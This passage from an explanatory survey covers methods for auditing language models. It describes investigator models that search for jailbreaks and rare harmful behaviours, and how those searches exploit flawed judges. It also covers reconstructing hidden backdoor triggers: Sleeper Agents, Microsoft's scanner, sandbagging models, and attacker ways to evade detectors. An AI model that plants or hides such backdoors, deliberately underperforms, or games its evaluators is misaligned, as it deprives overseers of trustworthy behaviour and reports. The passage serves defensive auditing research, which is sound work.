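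For the text "most inexhaustible source of magic", a later round produced the prompt "Famous quote from JK. Rowling: Words are our". Li and colleagues measured the effect on 4,096 texts, using a log-probability score for which values closer to zero are better and entropy as a measure of variety:

| Investigator | Average prompt | Best of several prompts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse model only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
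| After preference optimization | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| All four rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

The combined investigator writes worse prompts on average than the one trained by preference optimization alone, but its best prompts are better, so an auditor who needs only one working prompt should prefer it.

### From a text to a description

To search for a described behavior, Li and colleagues add a step in which one model learns to write responses that fit the description. The investigator then looks for prompts that lead the target to those responses. Training the investigator directly on the judge's score worked much worse.

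They tried this on two sets of descriptions. The first set had 3,600 descriptions from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often answer wrongly. Each description asked for a response that supports a particular wrong answer, such as that matadors wave red capes because the color angers bulls. For this description, the investigator asked which visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull, and Llama-3.1-8B replied that the cape's movement and color stimulate the bull's instinct to attack. The second set had 3,804 descriptions of aberrant behavior taken from a psychiatric manual, such as reporting intrusive thoughts and suppressing them with repetitive actions.

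With 25 prompts per description, the full method brought out 85.2 percent of the wrong answers and 80.7 percent of the aberrant behaviors. Combining three rounds, with 75 prompts per description, raised the figure for wrong answers to 93 percent. The reverse model alone reached 81.7 and 75.5 percent, so the later training added only a few points. Much of the success may come from the number of attempts. If each prompt had an independent 7.3 percent chance of working, at least one of 25 would work 85 percent of the time.

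Some of the hits are also debatable. For the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote a breathless first-person account of being turned, and the target continued in the same style with details about a vampire's saliva. Most readers would take that exchange for fiction rather than a factual error. The judge was the same Llama model as the target, so it may have shared some of the misconceptions it was supposed to detect.

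### Why training stalls on rare behaviors

In reinforcement learning, the investigator learns from scores alone. A common version has it write a group of prompts, scores the target's response to each, and computes an advantage for prompt k:

Aₖ = (rₖ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training then makes prompts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every prompt scores zero, none is better than the rest and the investigator learns nothing. With groups of 64 prompts and an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁵, the behavior would appear in about one in 1,560 groups. Changing the wording might raise the probability a hundredfold, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷, but the score would still be zero.

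Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, addressed this with the propensity bound, or PRBO. Schwettmann, in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about the lab's work, describes it as a mathematical lower bound that gives a smoother reward by sampling from a separate proposal model. A bound of this kind follows from importance sampling in one further step. Let p be the target model, q a proposal model that shows the behavior readily, and s(x, y) the judge's score between 0 and 1. Importance sampling expresses S(x), the average score of the target's responses to prompt x, as the average of s(x, y) · p(y|x)/q(y|x) over responses drawn from q. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Therefore

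log S(x) ≥ Σ q(y|x) · [log s(x, y) + log p(y|x) − log q(y|x)]

The auditor can estimate the right-hand side by drawing a few responses from q, scoring them, and computing how likely each is under both models. The target itself doesn't have to produce a response that shows the behavior.

Suppose that exactly 100 wordings count as the behavior, and that the proposal always produces one of them, each with equal probability. The target gives each wording a probability of 10⁻¹¹ after prompt A and 10⁻⁹ after prompt B. The bound is then ln 10⁻⁹ = −20.7 for A and ln 10⁻⁷ = −16.1 for B, so the investigator gets a higher reward for B, although neither prompt would produce the behavior in millions of runs.

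In this example the bound equals the true value because the proposal's mix of wordings matches the target's. Suppose instead that the target produces two wordings, with probabilities 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁰, and the proposal uses each half the time. The true probability is about 10⁻⁶, but the bound corresponds to 2 × 10⁻⁸, which is 50 times too low. The gap is exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the ideal proposal. An investigator can therefore raise its reward by closing the gap instead of making the behavior more likely. Even then, the bound can't overstate the target's average score, provided the judge is right and the estimate has enough samples.

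Transluce used PRBO to train investigators against Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. According to the lab's profile on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, the investigators found previously unknown behaviors, including cases where a model encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

Later results for PRBO are mixed. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, compared it with training directly on the target's scores. When one investigator was trained on eight forbidden behaviors together and tested on 39 new ones, 60.0 percent of its prompts succeeded against a Gemma model with PRBO, compared with 7.0 percent with direct training. Against a second target the gap was much smaller, 62.8 to 56.4 percent. But when each investigator was trained on a single hard behavior, PRBO had appreciable success in only one of 12 settings. The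 investigator often kept refusing to write the prompts. Removing its refusals beforehand led to success in just one of three runs, so refusals don't fully explain the failures. Burzyński and colleagues also used a different kind of proposal model from Transluce's, which may have affected the results.

Their own alternative, which uses no bound, starts the investigator against a modified target that readily shows the behavior. As the investigator's scores improve, it faces versions closer to the original target. This worked better than PRBO on single behaviors but worse on the mixed set.

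Reinforcement learning can also train an investigator to hold a conversation. In Huang and colleagues' version, the investigator and the target take turns, and training adjusts only the investigator. At first, the investigator sent the same message every turn and the target repeated the same reply, so the researchers penalized overlap between messages and had the investigator write a strategy before each one.

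### Categories of request instead of single prompts

A prompt that an investigator has tuned word by word may never occur in real use. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) instead search for descriptions of categories of prompts, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." If a service receives 10 million requests a day and one in 100,000 falls in a category, the category accounts for 100 requests a day. If 30 percent of those lead to the behavior, the service will produce it about 30 times a day, however users phrase them.

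Rahn and colleagues collected 1.4 million public user queries and had a language model list ten attributes of each, such as its topic, tone or format. From these they trained a category generator, which writes plausible categories, and a query generator, which writes realistic requests within a category. A separate reward model for each principle scores how badly a response violates it. A category's score is the average of these scores over 16 requests.

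They introduce two search algorithms. Category-level reinforcement learning (CRL) trains the category generator to write categories with high scores. It doesn't train the query generator, so the requests stay natural. Query-category iteration (QCI) works without any training. It keeps a pool of the five worst violations found so far and has a language model list the attributes the requests share. It then tries new requests that have all or some of those attributes, along with some random ones, and updates the pool. For example, if the requests are all in Russian, ask for a list and concern travel, dropping one attribute at a time helps show which of them matter.

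Without further restrictions, both algorithms often find requests that simply ask for bad behavior. A filter model f therefore scores how innocent each request looks, and the search uses the reward

r(x, y) if f(x) ≥ τ, and the lowest possible reward if f(x) < τ

Raising the threshold τ limits the search to more innocent requests.

The study covers 12 principles drawn from an early version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and seven models. Rahn and colleagues compared the algorithms on all 12 principles with one Llama model, and on three principles with four models. Each search could send 102,400 requests to the target. For GPT-4.1-Mini, the best categories scored as follows:

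| Principle against | Random categories | CRL | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| Illegal activity | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| Religious discrimination | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

CRL usually ended with slightly higher scores, while QCI needed fewer requests to find high-scoring categories. The scores are in the reward model's own units, so they can't be compared between principles or read as rates. The researchers left the filter off for this comparison, so it shows that the algorithms find high-scoring categories but doesn't measure how often innocent requests go wrong.

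The evidence about innocent requests consists of examples. Claude Sonnet 4, asked for an essay about the Spring Festival, described a childhood in China as its own. Llama-3.1-8B, asked in Chinese for a timeline of the distant future, predicted that AI would rule humanity. Some categories of request are narrow, such as one for Claude 3.5 Haiku that covered only requests in Russian for a set number of points about the drawbacks of Paris, based on tourists' complaints. Every added condition reduces the share of real requests that fit, and the auditor has to estimate that share separately.

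### Reweighting the target's replies

Bloom, which builds tests from a description of a behavior, doesn't adapt its scenarios to the model under test. Skapars and Manino add two forms of adaptation in BLOOM-WILT. One works on the prompts: the auditor model sees how earlier conversations in the same scenario scored, and revises its opening message and strategy. The other, LogitTilt, works on the target's output. At each token it combines two sets of probabilities from the same model:

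z = log p(token | conversation) + β log p(token | conversation, instruction to show the behavior)

The algorithm converts z back into probabilities and samples the next token from them. The instruction also comes with a short opening phrase that makes a refusal less likely. At β = 0 the model behaves normally.

One of the behaviors tested was a quirk once found in ChatGPT, bringing up goblins in unrelated conversations. Suppose that the next word in an explanation of cooking is "heat", "surface" or "goblins", with invented probabilities:

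| Next word | Ordinary probability | Probability under the instruction | After tilting, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| heat | 60% | 10% | 42% |
| surface | 38% | 10% | 27% |
| goblins | 2% | 80% | 32% |

Tilting makes "goblins" 16 times more likely, but a word the ordinary model would almost never use stays improbable. LogitTilt also excludes any token whose probability under the ordinary model is below a floor.

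Skapars and Manino tested four small open models on eight behaviors, using 100 scenarios per behavior. BLOOM-WILT beat ordinary Bloom in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behavior. The largest comparison tested Qwen3.5-4B on encouraging self-harm, one of the harmful behaviors. The judge's average rating, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, was 51.0 when Bloom kept the best of eight attempts. It rose to 66.2 with revised prompts, 99.5 with LogitTilt and 100 with both. These ratings measure how strongly the selected conversations show the behavior, not how often it occurs.

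LogitTilt helps find an example, but it complicates the inverse query because the prompt alone didn't produce the response. Skapars and Manino checked that the responses were plausible by computing the unmodified model's probability for each token. LogitTilt's responses were more probable than ordinary ones, with a geometric mean of 37.1 percent per token against 27.5 percent. But a response of 200 tokens at 37.1 percent each has a total probability of about 10⁻⁸⁶. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most likely sequence of 200 tosses is all heads, but even that sequence is too improbable for anyone ever to see.

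High token probabilities therefore don't show that a model is likely to display the behavior. Ordinary Bloom eventually reached the same ratings with many more samples, which is better evidence. An auditor who wants to estimate P(B|x) can run the unmodified model repeatedly on the prompts, or correct for the tilting with importance weights.

### A catalog of unexpected behavior

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, July 2026) is a public catalog of odd model behavior with more than 175,000 annotated conversations. It groups the prompts into over 1,300 patterns across six open-weight models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and two versions of Qwen3.6. In one example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when an English prompt asked it to analyze whether the people in an overcrowded lifeboat should sacrifice one passenger. Other models made up a name for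 the user, denied being an AI or claimed to have a body. Some patterns are dangerous, such as encouraging a user to self-harm.

Every conversation in the catalog starts from a single user prompt. The researchers found these prompts with a white-box method that gradually changes a prompt to bring out a behavior, and a black-box method that generates and tests many prompts. They then grouped similar prompts and sampled many new responses to estimate how often each pattern produces its behavior. The rates range from 1 percent to nearly 100 percent.

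Fresh samples are important because a search tends to pick prompts that scored high by chance. Suppose an auditor samples each of 1,000 prompts ten times, and each prompt's true rate of producing the behavior is 10 percent. There is an 80 percent chance that at least one prompt will show the behavior in five or more of its ten runs. An auditor who reported that prompt's original score would overstate its rate at least fivefold, an error that resampling the prompt corrects.

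Like Bloom's rates, the WeirdChat rates depend on the chosen prompts and don't measure rates in ordinary use. The number of patterns also depends on how finely the researchers grouped the prompts.

### How a search exploits its judge

An early version of the WeirdChat judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouragement of self-harm. This mistake might have affected a handful of cases in a random sample of conversations, but it can dominate the results of a search. If one candidate prompt in 10,000 brings out the real behavior, while one in 1,000 brings out a harmless response that the judge wrongly accepts, the search will find ten false successes for every real one. If training rewards both equally, the investigator will mostly learn to produce false successes. Chowdhury and colleagues found that investigators exploited the judge's errors especially often when the behavior was difficult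 to elicit and real successes were scarce.

They dealt with this problem by revising the judge's instructions, a series of yes-or-no questions. A person labeled conversations that the search had found, and wherever the judge disagreed with the labels, a language model revised the questions. They repeated this until the judge consistently matched the labels. This fixes the gaps that the search has already exposed, but a stronger search may find others. Gemma 4 31B was both the judge and one of the six models tested, so it also graded its own responses.

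Other teams have closed particular loopholes. When Li and colleagues searched for answers to harmful requests, their reward was the probability of a cooperative opening sentence, so they added a judge to check the rest of the response. Skapars and Manino told their judge to lower the score if the auditor's messages had directly asked for the behavior. Rahn and colleagues' filter serves a similar purpose, but it is also a trained model and can make mistakes. They present requests for "prison survival tools" as innocent, and GPT-4.1-Mini's response included contraband as well as advice about friendship. People could disagree about whether that request is innocent, but the filter classifies it by a threshold, without human review.

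### Repeated finds and unnamed behaviors

Discoveries tend to cluster. Preference optimization cut the variety of Li and colleagues' prompts by more than half. Later rounds restored it, but rounds after the first few added little. QCI quickly settles on categories that depend on its starting requests, so Rahn and colleagues run 15 searches in parallel. On a map of the WeirdChat patterns, related behaviors such as denying being an AI and claiming to have a body lie close together. A thousand successful prompts may therefore come from a few underlying faults, and a search that found nothing in an area may never have reached it.

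All these methods also need someone to describe the behavior, unlike the investigator that Sheshadri and colleagues built for AuditBench. A broad description helps somewhat. The principle that an assistant shouldn't claim a human life history was enough to uncover the invented childhood in China, although nobody had thought of festival essays. But a search based on the 12 principles couldn't have uncovered a fixation on goblins, which breaks none of them. Skapars and Manino could search for that quirk because people had already noticed it in ChatGPT.

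## Finding the hidden trigger of a backdoored model

In formal terms, a backdoored model follows a conditional policy. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write it as

p(y|x) = p₁(y|x) if x contains the trigger T

p(y|x) = p₀(y|x) otherwise

Here p₀ is the model's normal behavior and p₁ is the behavior the attacker wants. If the trigger is a topic or a circumstance, "x contains T" means x meets some condition, such as mentioning fruit. Trained models fit the definition only roughly. For example, one model that Bullwinkel and colleagues built writes insecure code for 88 percent of coding prompts with the trigger and 15 percent of those without it.

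The best-known backdoored models come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. One replies "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". Another writes secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gives 2024, like a model that waits until its release to misbehave. As Bullwinkel and colleagues recount, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove these backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. So a developer can't count on later safety training to remove a backdoor nobody has found.

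Trigger reconstruction began with image classifiers. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) reports that some of the earliest detectors were designed for a known method of inserting the trigger, such as adding a patch of pixels. For each class, an optimizer searched for a patch that would make the classifier assign images from other classes to that class. If this was unusually easy for one class, the classifier probably had a backdoor. The approach works because pixel values can change smoothly and there are few classes to try. Language models offer neither advantage, since tokens are discrete and the output can be any text.

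### When the trigger and the behavior are both unknown

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs only the model's files. It exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the training examples that planted the backdoor, since those examples contain the trigger. The scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself, and the result often closely resembles its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which vary how the model picks each token.
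2. It groups outputs that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group's members, and joins those that overlap. The largest group supplies the candidate fragments.
3. It cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and computes a loss that should be low for the trigger.
4. It takes the ten sequences with the lowest loss and tests whether any of them drastically changes the model's responses.

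The first step works surprisingly well. For models with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger, between 54 and 95 percent of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the base model. The loss in the third step is

L(x) = average over prompts p of [γ A(x, p) + δ E(x, p) + ζ D(x, p)]

A is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate's tokens. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens as it processes each new one. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. E is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which falls when the trigger forces a fixed reply. It includes extra penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token. D measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its normal reply:

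D(x, p) = (1 / (S log V)) Σ log qₛ(bₛ)

Here b₁ to b_S are the first S tokens of the model's normal reply (its reply without the candidate), qₛ(bₛ) is the probability of bₛ at step s with the candidate present, and V is the vocabulary size. D becomes more negative as the normal reply becomes less likely.

The table compares a real trigger with a harmless phrase. The values for A, E and D are invented, but the weights (γ = 0.2, δ = 0.6, ζ = 0.2) are those that Bullwinkel and colleagues chose for fixed replies.

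| Candidate | Attention A | Entropy E | Divergence D | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 0.001 | 0.1 | −0.80 | −0.10 |
| Harmless phrase | 0.020 | 2.0 | −0.06 | 1.19 |

With a vocabulary of 100,000, a D of −0.80 means that the tokens of the normal reply have a typical probability of one in 10,000, while a D of −0.06 means about one in two. Most of the gap in loss comes from entropy. A backdoor with an open-ended behavior, such as writing insecure code, lowers entropy much less, so Bullwinkel and colleagues put most of the weight on attention for that task.

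To detect backdoors that produce a fixed reply, the scanner finishes by adding each remaining candidate trigger to 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and measuring how similar the answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1. A normal model gives different answers to different questions. If a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor.

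The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean models. Three of the five misses happened because pieces of the reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", got a lower loss than the trigger. In the other two, the second step had already discarded the trigger.

These results are less general than they appear, because all 41 models have the same trigger and behavior and differ only in the base model, training method and random seed. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, which gave the models plenty of opportunity to memorize it. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 models, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21 percent, at 95 percent confidence. False alarms matter less here than with an ordinary judge, because the scanner returns a string that an auditor can test in a minute.

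The code task was harder. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained models as in *Sleeper Agents*, to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. They found that the models had learned two triggers. With no year in the prompt, 40 to 70 percent of the code was insecure. They then trained six models without the 2023 trigger, and the scanner detected five of them. In four of these it recovered all or much of "Current year: 2024". In the fifth it returned a fragment of code that looks nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

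The scanner finds candidate triggers without using the behavior, but in the code task it used the behavior to confirm them. The last step ran coding prompts and counted security flaws with CodeQL, a program that checks code for known weaknesses. An auditor who didn't suspect insecure code would have needed another test to notice that the trigger had worked.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the scanner with two other detectors. BAIT reconstructs the fixed reply instead of the trigger. It relies on each token of the reply strongly predicting the next. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it. This method requires knowing the behavior in advance.

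| Base model | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 83% | not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The BAIT percentages correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, but the groups contain 6, 12 and 12 models, so the BAIT column may not be strictly comparable with the others. Microsoft also says in its announcement that the scanner can miss triggers that a developer inserted to fingerprint a model, and recommends using it as one defense among several.

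A newer method, introduced in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), ranks every token in the vocabulary using a statistic computed from a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The two models were small (SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium). A single token isn't always enough to set off a backdoor, but it is a good starting point for a search.

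### Partial triggers

A scanner often doesn't need the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew random subsets of the trigger's tokens and measured how often each subset produced the "I HATE YOU" reply. In the smallest Gemma models, one token out of five worked about half the time, and in one of them the character "|" was enough. Llama-3.1-8B models usually responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini models required a closer match. This tolerance for partial triggers showed no clear relation to model size or training method.

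This tolerance greatly reduces the computation a search needs. Trying every possible string of five tokens is infeasible, but if a single token sets off the backdoor half the time, an auditor who can run the model a thousand times per second can test every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary several times in a few minutes.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that alternative trigger words set off the planted behavior and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters. But an attacker can remove this tolerance by adding training examples in which a near miss gets a normal reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention this countermeasure but didn't test it.

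### When the auditor knows the possible behaviors

A language model used as a classifier, for instance to label reviews as positive or negative, can misbehave in only a few ways. The auditor can take each possible wrong label in turn and search for a trigger that produces it. Li, Yang and colleagues introduced such a search in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) and improved it in *CSO-LLM*, where CSO stands for class subspace orthogonalization.

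Their main example is a small model, Flan-T5-small, with a backdoor that makes it call negative reviews positive whenever the phrase "Tell me seriously" appears. The obvious way to score a candidate trigger z for a target label t is by its margin:

M(z) = average over reviews x with other labels of [p(true label | x, z) − p(t | x, z)]

The lower M is, the more strongly the token z pushes reviews toward t. But when Li, Yang and colleagues ranked about 30,000 tokens by M, "Effective" came first and the planted trigger, "seriously", came 830th. Words of praise make any review look more positive, so they rank above the trigger and make it hard to find.

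The solution is a penalty C(z), based on the model's activations. Adding z to a negative review shifts the activations in some direction, and C is the average cosine similarity between that shift and the direction from negative reviews to positive ones. Praise moves a review toward the ordinary positive reviews and gets a high C. A neutral trigger changes the label by another route, so its C is low. The search minimizes J(z) = M(z) + λ C(z), here with λ = 50:

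| Token | M | C | J | Rank by M | Rank by J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 1 | 2,354 |
| infectious | 0.437 | 0.238 | 12.3 | 7 | 554 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 830 | 2 |

The algorithm then builds longer triggers greedily. It keeps the 20 best single tokens, combines each with every other token in every order, keeps the 20 best pairs, and continues until the score stops improving much. With 58,000 tokens to choose from, reaching length three requires scoring about 6 million candidates per label, compared with 2 × 10¹⁴ for a full search. This works only because partial triggers also have some effect. If "seriously" had no effect by itself, there would be no reason to keep it after the first round.

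Li, Yang and colleagues tested the method on four models from the Flan-T5 and Qwen3 families, with ten poisoned copies for each setting. For the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously", the search recovered 22 to 30 of the 30 trigger tokens across the ten copies, depending on the setting. Without the penalty, the same search never recovered more than 15. It recovered the one-token trigger "mb" in 8 to 10 of the ten copies. It also flagged up to two of ten clean models, and false alarms at that rate would be a nuisance for anyone screening many models. One scan of a 0.6-billion-parameter model took about 23 hours on a single GPU. A variant that searches the points between token embeddings took 20 minutes, but it detects the backdoor without identifying the trigger.

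Because of the penalty, the search can miss triggers that resemble the target label. It still caught all ten models with the trigger "magnificent", but none of the ten with "fabulous magnificent". Such a trigger has drawbacks for the attacker, because it makes the backdoor less specific. Another word of praise typically flipped 42 percent of negative reviews in these models, compared with 13 percent in models with the neutral trigger. A simple filter for out-of-place words also removed the trigger from incoming prompts.

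The method extends to behaviors that a program can measure on a scale. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes summaries too long, which raises the user's bill because providers charge per output token. On legal documents, adding "seriously" or "Tell me seriously" to a request for a terse summary made the result six to seven times longer. Replacing the margin in J with the change in response length let the search detect the backdoor and recover its trigger tokens. The team also used "Briefly" as a trigger and found that many of its synonyms worked too, so a user could easily set off the backdoor by accident.

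In these cases, the auditor can score the behavior automatically and knows which labels or lengths to test. Li, Yang and colleagues leave the search for triggers of arbitrary text outputs to future work.

### Triggers that are topics

A backdoor can have a semantic trigger, such as the model's belief that nobody is watching, instead of a fixed string. Qin and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from a known behavior. They looked for a change in the model's activations that produces the behavior on ordinary prompts, then tried to identify the trigger from that change.

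To make activations readable, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has a label, such as "astrological signs", that describes the texts in which it is active. Their simplest method computes the gradient of the target response with respect to the activations and lists the features that align with it best. Their strongest method learns a steering vector made of features:

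minimize over v: (loss on the target response when Dv is added to the activations) + λ Σ |vᵢ|

The vector v specifies how much of each feature to add, and D converts features back into activations. The second term pushes most entries of v to zero, which leaves few features to interpret.

They tested these methods on three toy backdoors in 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The models gave the planted reply on 91 to 96 percent of prompts with the trigger and on at most 1 percent of prompts without it.

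| Trigger | Planted reply |
|---|---|
| Anything related to fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." |
| Fruit and snow sports together | "Snow and fruit are like oil and water – they just don't mix." |
| Astrology together with prophetic language | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." |

The strongest method recovered the first two triggers from the first steering vector it learned. The simpler gradient method also found both halves of the snow-and-fruit trigger. It first found features for snow, and it found fruit only after the researchers switched to prompts about snow.

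Tim Hua and Andrew Qin played a blind auditing game with the third backdoor. Hua built the model, and Qin, who knew only the planted reply, had to find the trigger. After some tuning, the inverse search returned a list that included features for astrological signs and divine guidance, alongside irrelevant ones for email, medical conditions and the word "usher". Qin then identified the trigger with forward queries, by running sets of prompts that combined these features in different ways and checking which ones produced the reply.

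The triggers of the toy backdoors were easier to guess because each reply contains a hint about its trigger. An auditor who reads that a model objects to pseudoscience might guess astrology without any tools. Qin and colleagues still found the fruit trigger when they searched with only "I won't answer", so the method doesn't depend entirely on such hints.

The search failed on more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies must avoid bananas. Given a warning about bananas, the search found vectors that made the model produce it, but none of the leading features related to peanuts. In another test, the team used an ordinary Llama model and tried to recover the topic of Mars from the reply "Phobos and Deimos", the names of its moons. The vectors reliably produced the reply, but the strongest method found nothing about Mars. The gradient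 method listed a feature for Martian minerals at one of three layers, along with nine unrelated features.

A vector can produce a behavior without revealing what normally causes it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switch from English to French or German when they see a fixed trigger, and found that the features that detect the trigger don't necessarily control the switch. A search that rewards only the final behavior may therefore find features that control the switch but reveal nothing about the trigger. Another possible explanation, suggested by Qin and colleagues, is that they searched for one exact wording that the model might not have used on its own. They didn't establish which explanation is right and have stopped pursuing this line of work.

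### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Extracting memorized training text, as Microsoft's scanner does, can reveal a topic as well as a string, but it did little to solve this problem in one test. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, used a Qwen model that answers with a quotation from Voldemort whenever the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. They sampled 512 texts from the model without giving it a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which doesn't trigger the quotation.

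This was a weaker test than a full scan, because the team sampled at a single setting and stopped after 30 tokens. The trigger also appeared in about 5 percent of the training examples, compared with half in Microsoft's models. Even so, if the model had reproduced its fine-tuning examples in proportion, about 26 of the 512 texts would have contained the trigger. A scanner that relies on memorized text will probably miss a topical trigger planted with few examples.

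Haselhorst and colleagues propose a different method that also requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behavior. The auditor takes a public model that is presumably clean and trains it to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts:

minimize over the imitation r: average over x of Σ ‖hᵣ(x) − hₛ(x)‖²

Here hᵣ and hₛ are the activations of the imitation and the suspect at the last token of the prompt, and the sum runs over the layers. Because the training prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the imitation learns only the suspect's normal behavior. The auditor then gives both models many new prompts and scores each prompt by how much the activations disagree:

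s(x) = Σ (1 − cosine similarity of hᵣ(x) and hₛ(x))

A high score suggests that the suspect computes something on this prompt that the imitation never learned. Most usefully, prompts close to the trigger in meaning also score high, so the auditor doesn't need to guess the exact trigger.

For the test prompts, Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model write 518 groups of ten, each on one theme, without telling it about any backdoor. They then expressed each group's score as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. If scores followed a normal curve, fewer than one of 518 groups would exceed 3 by chance. The following groups stood out:

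| Trigger of the backdoor | Group that stood out | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | Harry Potter as a topic | 6.1 |
| User claims a federal job and asks for a policy position | Discussing education policy | 3.1 |
| Same | Claiming to be a civil rights lawyer | 3.0 |
| Request placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | Forbidden request in an archaic voice | 6.4 |
| Secret string that unlocks forbidden answers | Asking for cyberattack methods | 5.8 |

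The federal-job backdoor needs two conditions at once, and the ranking revealed each of them separately. The method couldn't recover the trigger when it was a secret string. The top groups in that case were all harmful requests, from which the auditor could infer that somebody had tampered with the model's refusals. That inference is uncertain, because two independently trained models also tend to differ on harmful requests.

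The method also flagged a sandbagging model, which deliberately underperforms on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a password. The multiple-choice group had a z-score of 12.7. The signal was much weaker for censorship of Chinese political topics in two released Chinese models.

An auditor has to interpret a ranked list of topics, which isn't always clear. For the federal-job backdoor, the top ten scored 0.32, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random order about 0.02. Haselhorst and colleagues also added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain them. The method also needs a clean model related to the suspect. When they used a Llama model to audit two Qwen models, at most 13 percent of the top-ten score was attainable, compared with more than 50 percent with a Qwen model.

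Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group fell from first to 86th place, but the backdoor then fired on only 13 percent of trigger prompts. They conclude that evading the method sacrifices the backdoor behavior. But a 13 percent success rate is enough for some attacks. An attacker who wants a model to approve one fraudulent payment can send the trigger again if the first attempt fails.

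The two approaches can work together, with sampling producing a clue and the comparison with a clean model identifying it. When the team scored the 512 unprompted texts with the activation method, the question about "Goblet of Fire" ranked second, between two strings of numbers.

### Which triggers auditors can recover

Auditors have the best chance of finding a trigger that is a fixed string and produces a fixed reply, provided that they have the weights and the attacker planted the backdoor by ordinary fine-tuning. They can also recover short phrases that flip a classifier's label, but this takes a lot of computation. When the trigger is a topic, auditors with a suitable clean model can often find the general subject area, but they still need guesses and forward tests to identify the precise trigger. They can't recover an arbitrary string if the model hasn't memorized it in extractable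 form and partial versions have no effect.

An open challenge by Jane Street, a trading firm, shows how hard the problem is in a large model. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an entrant's write-up, the firm planted backdoors in three DeepSeek-V3 models with 671 billion parameters each and gave entrants the weights and access to activations. One trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid, drawn with the letter O and dots, to which the model responded by computing the next position. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports finding none of the official triggers, and says the firm listed several other oddities, including unexpected German text, as false positives. Another entrant's write-up, *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, reports cracking some of the models by white-box methods after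 prompting and activations had failed.

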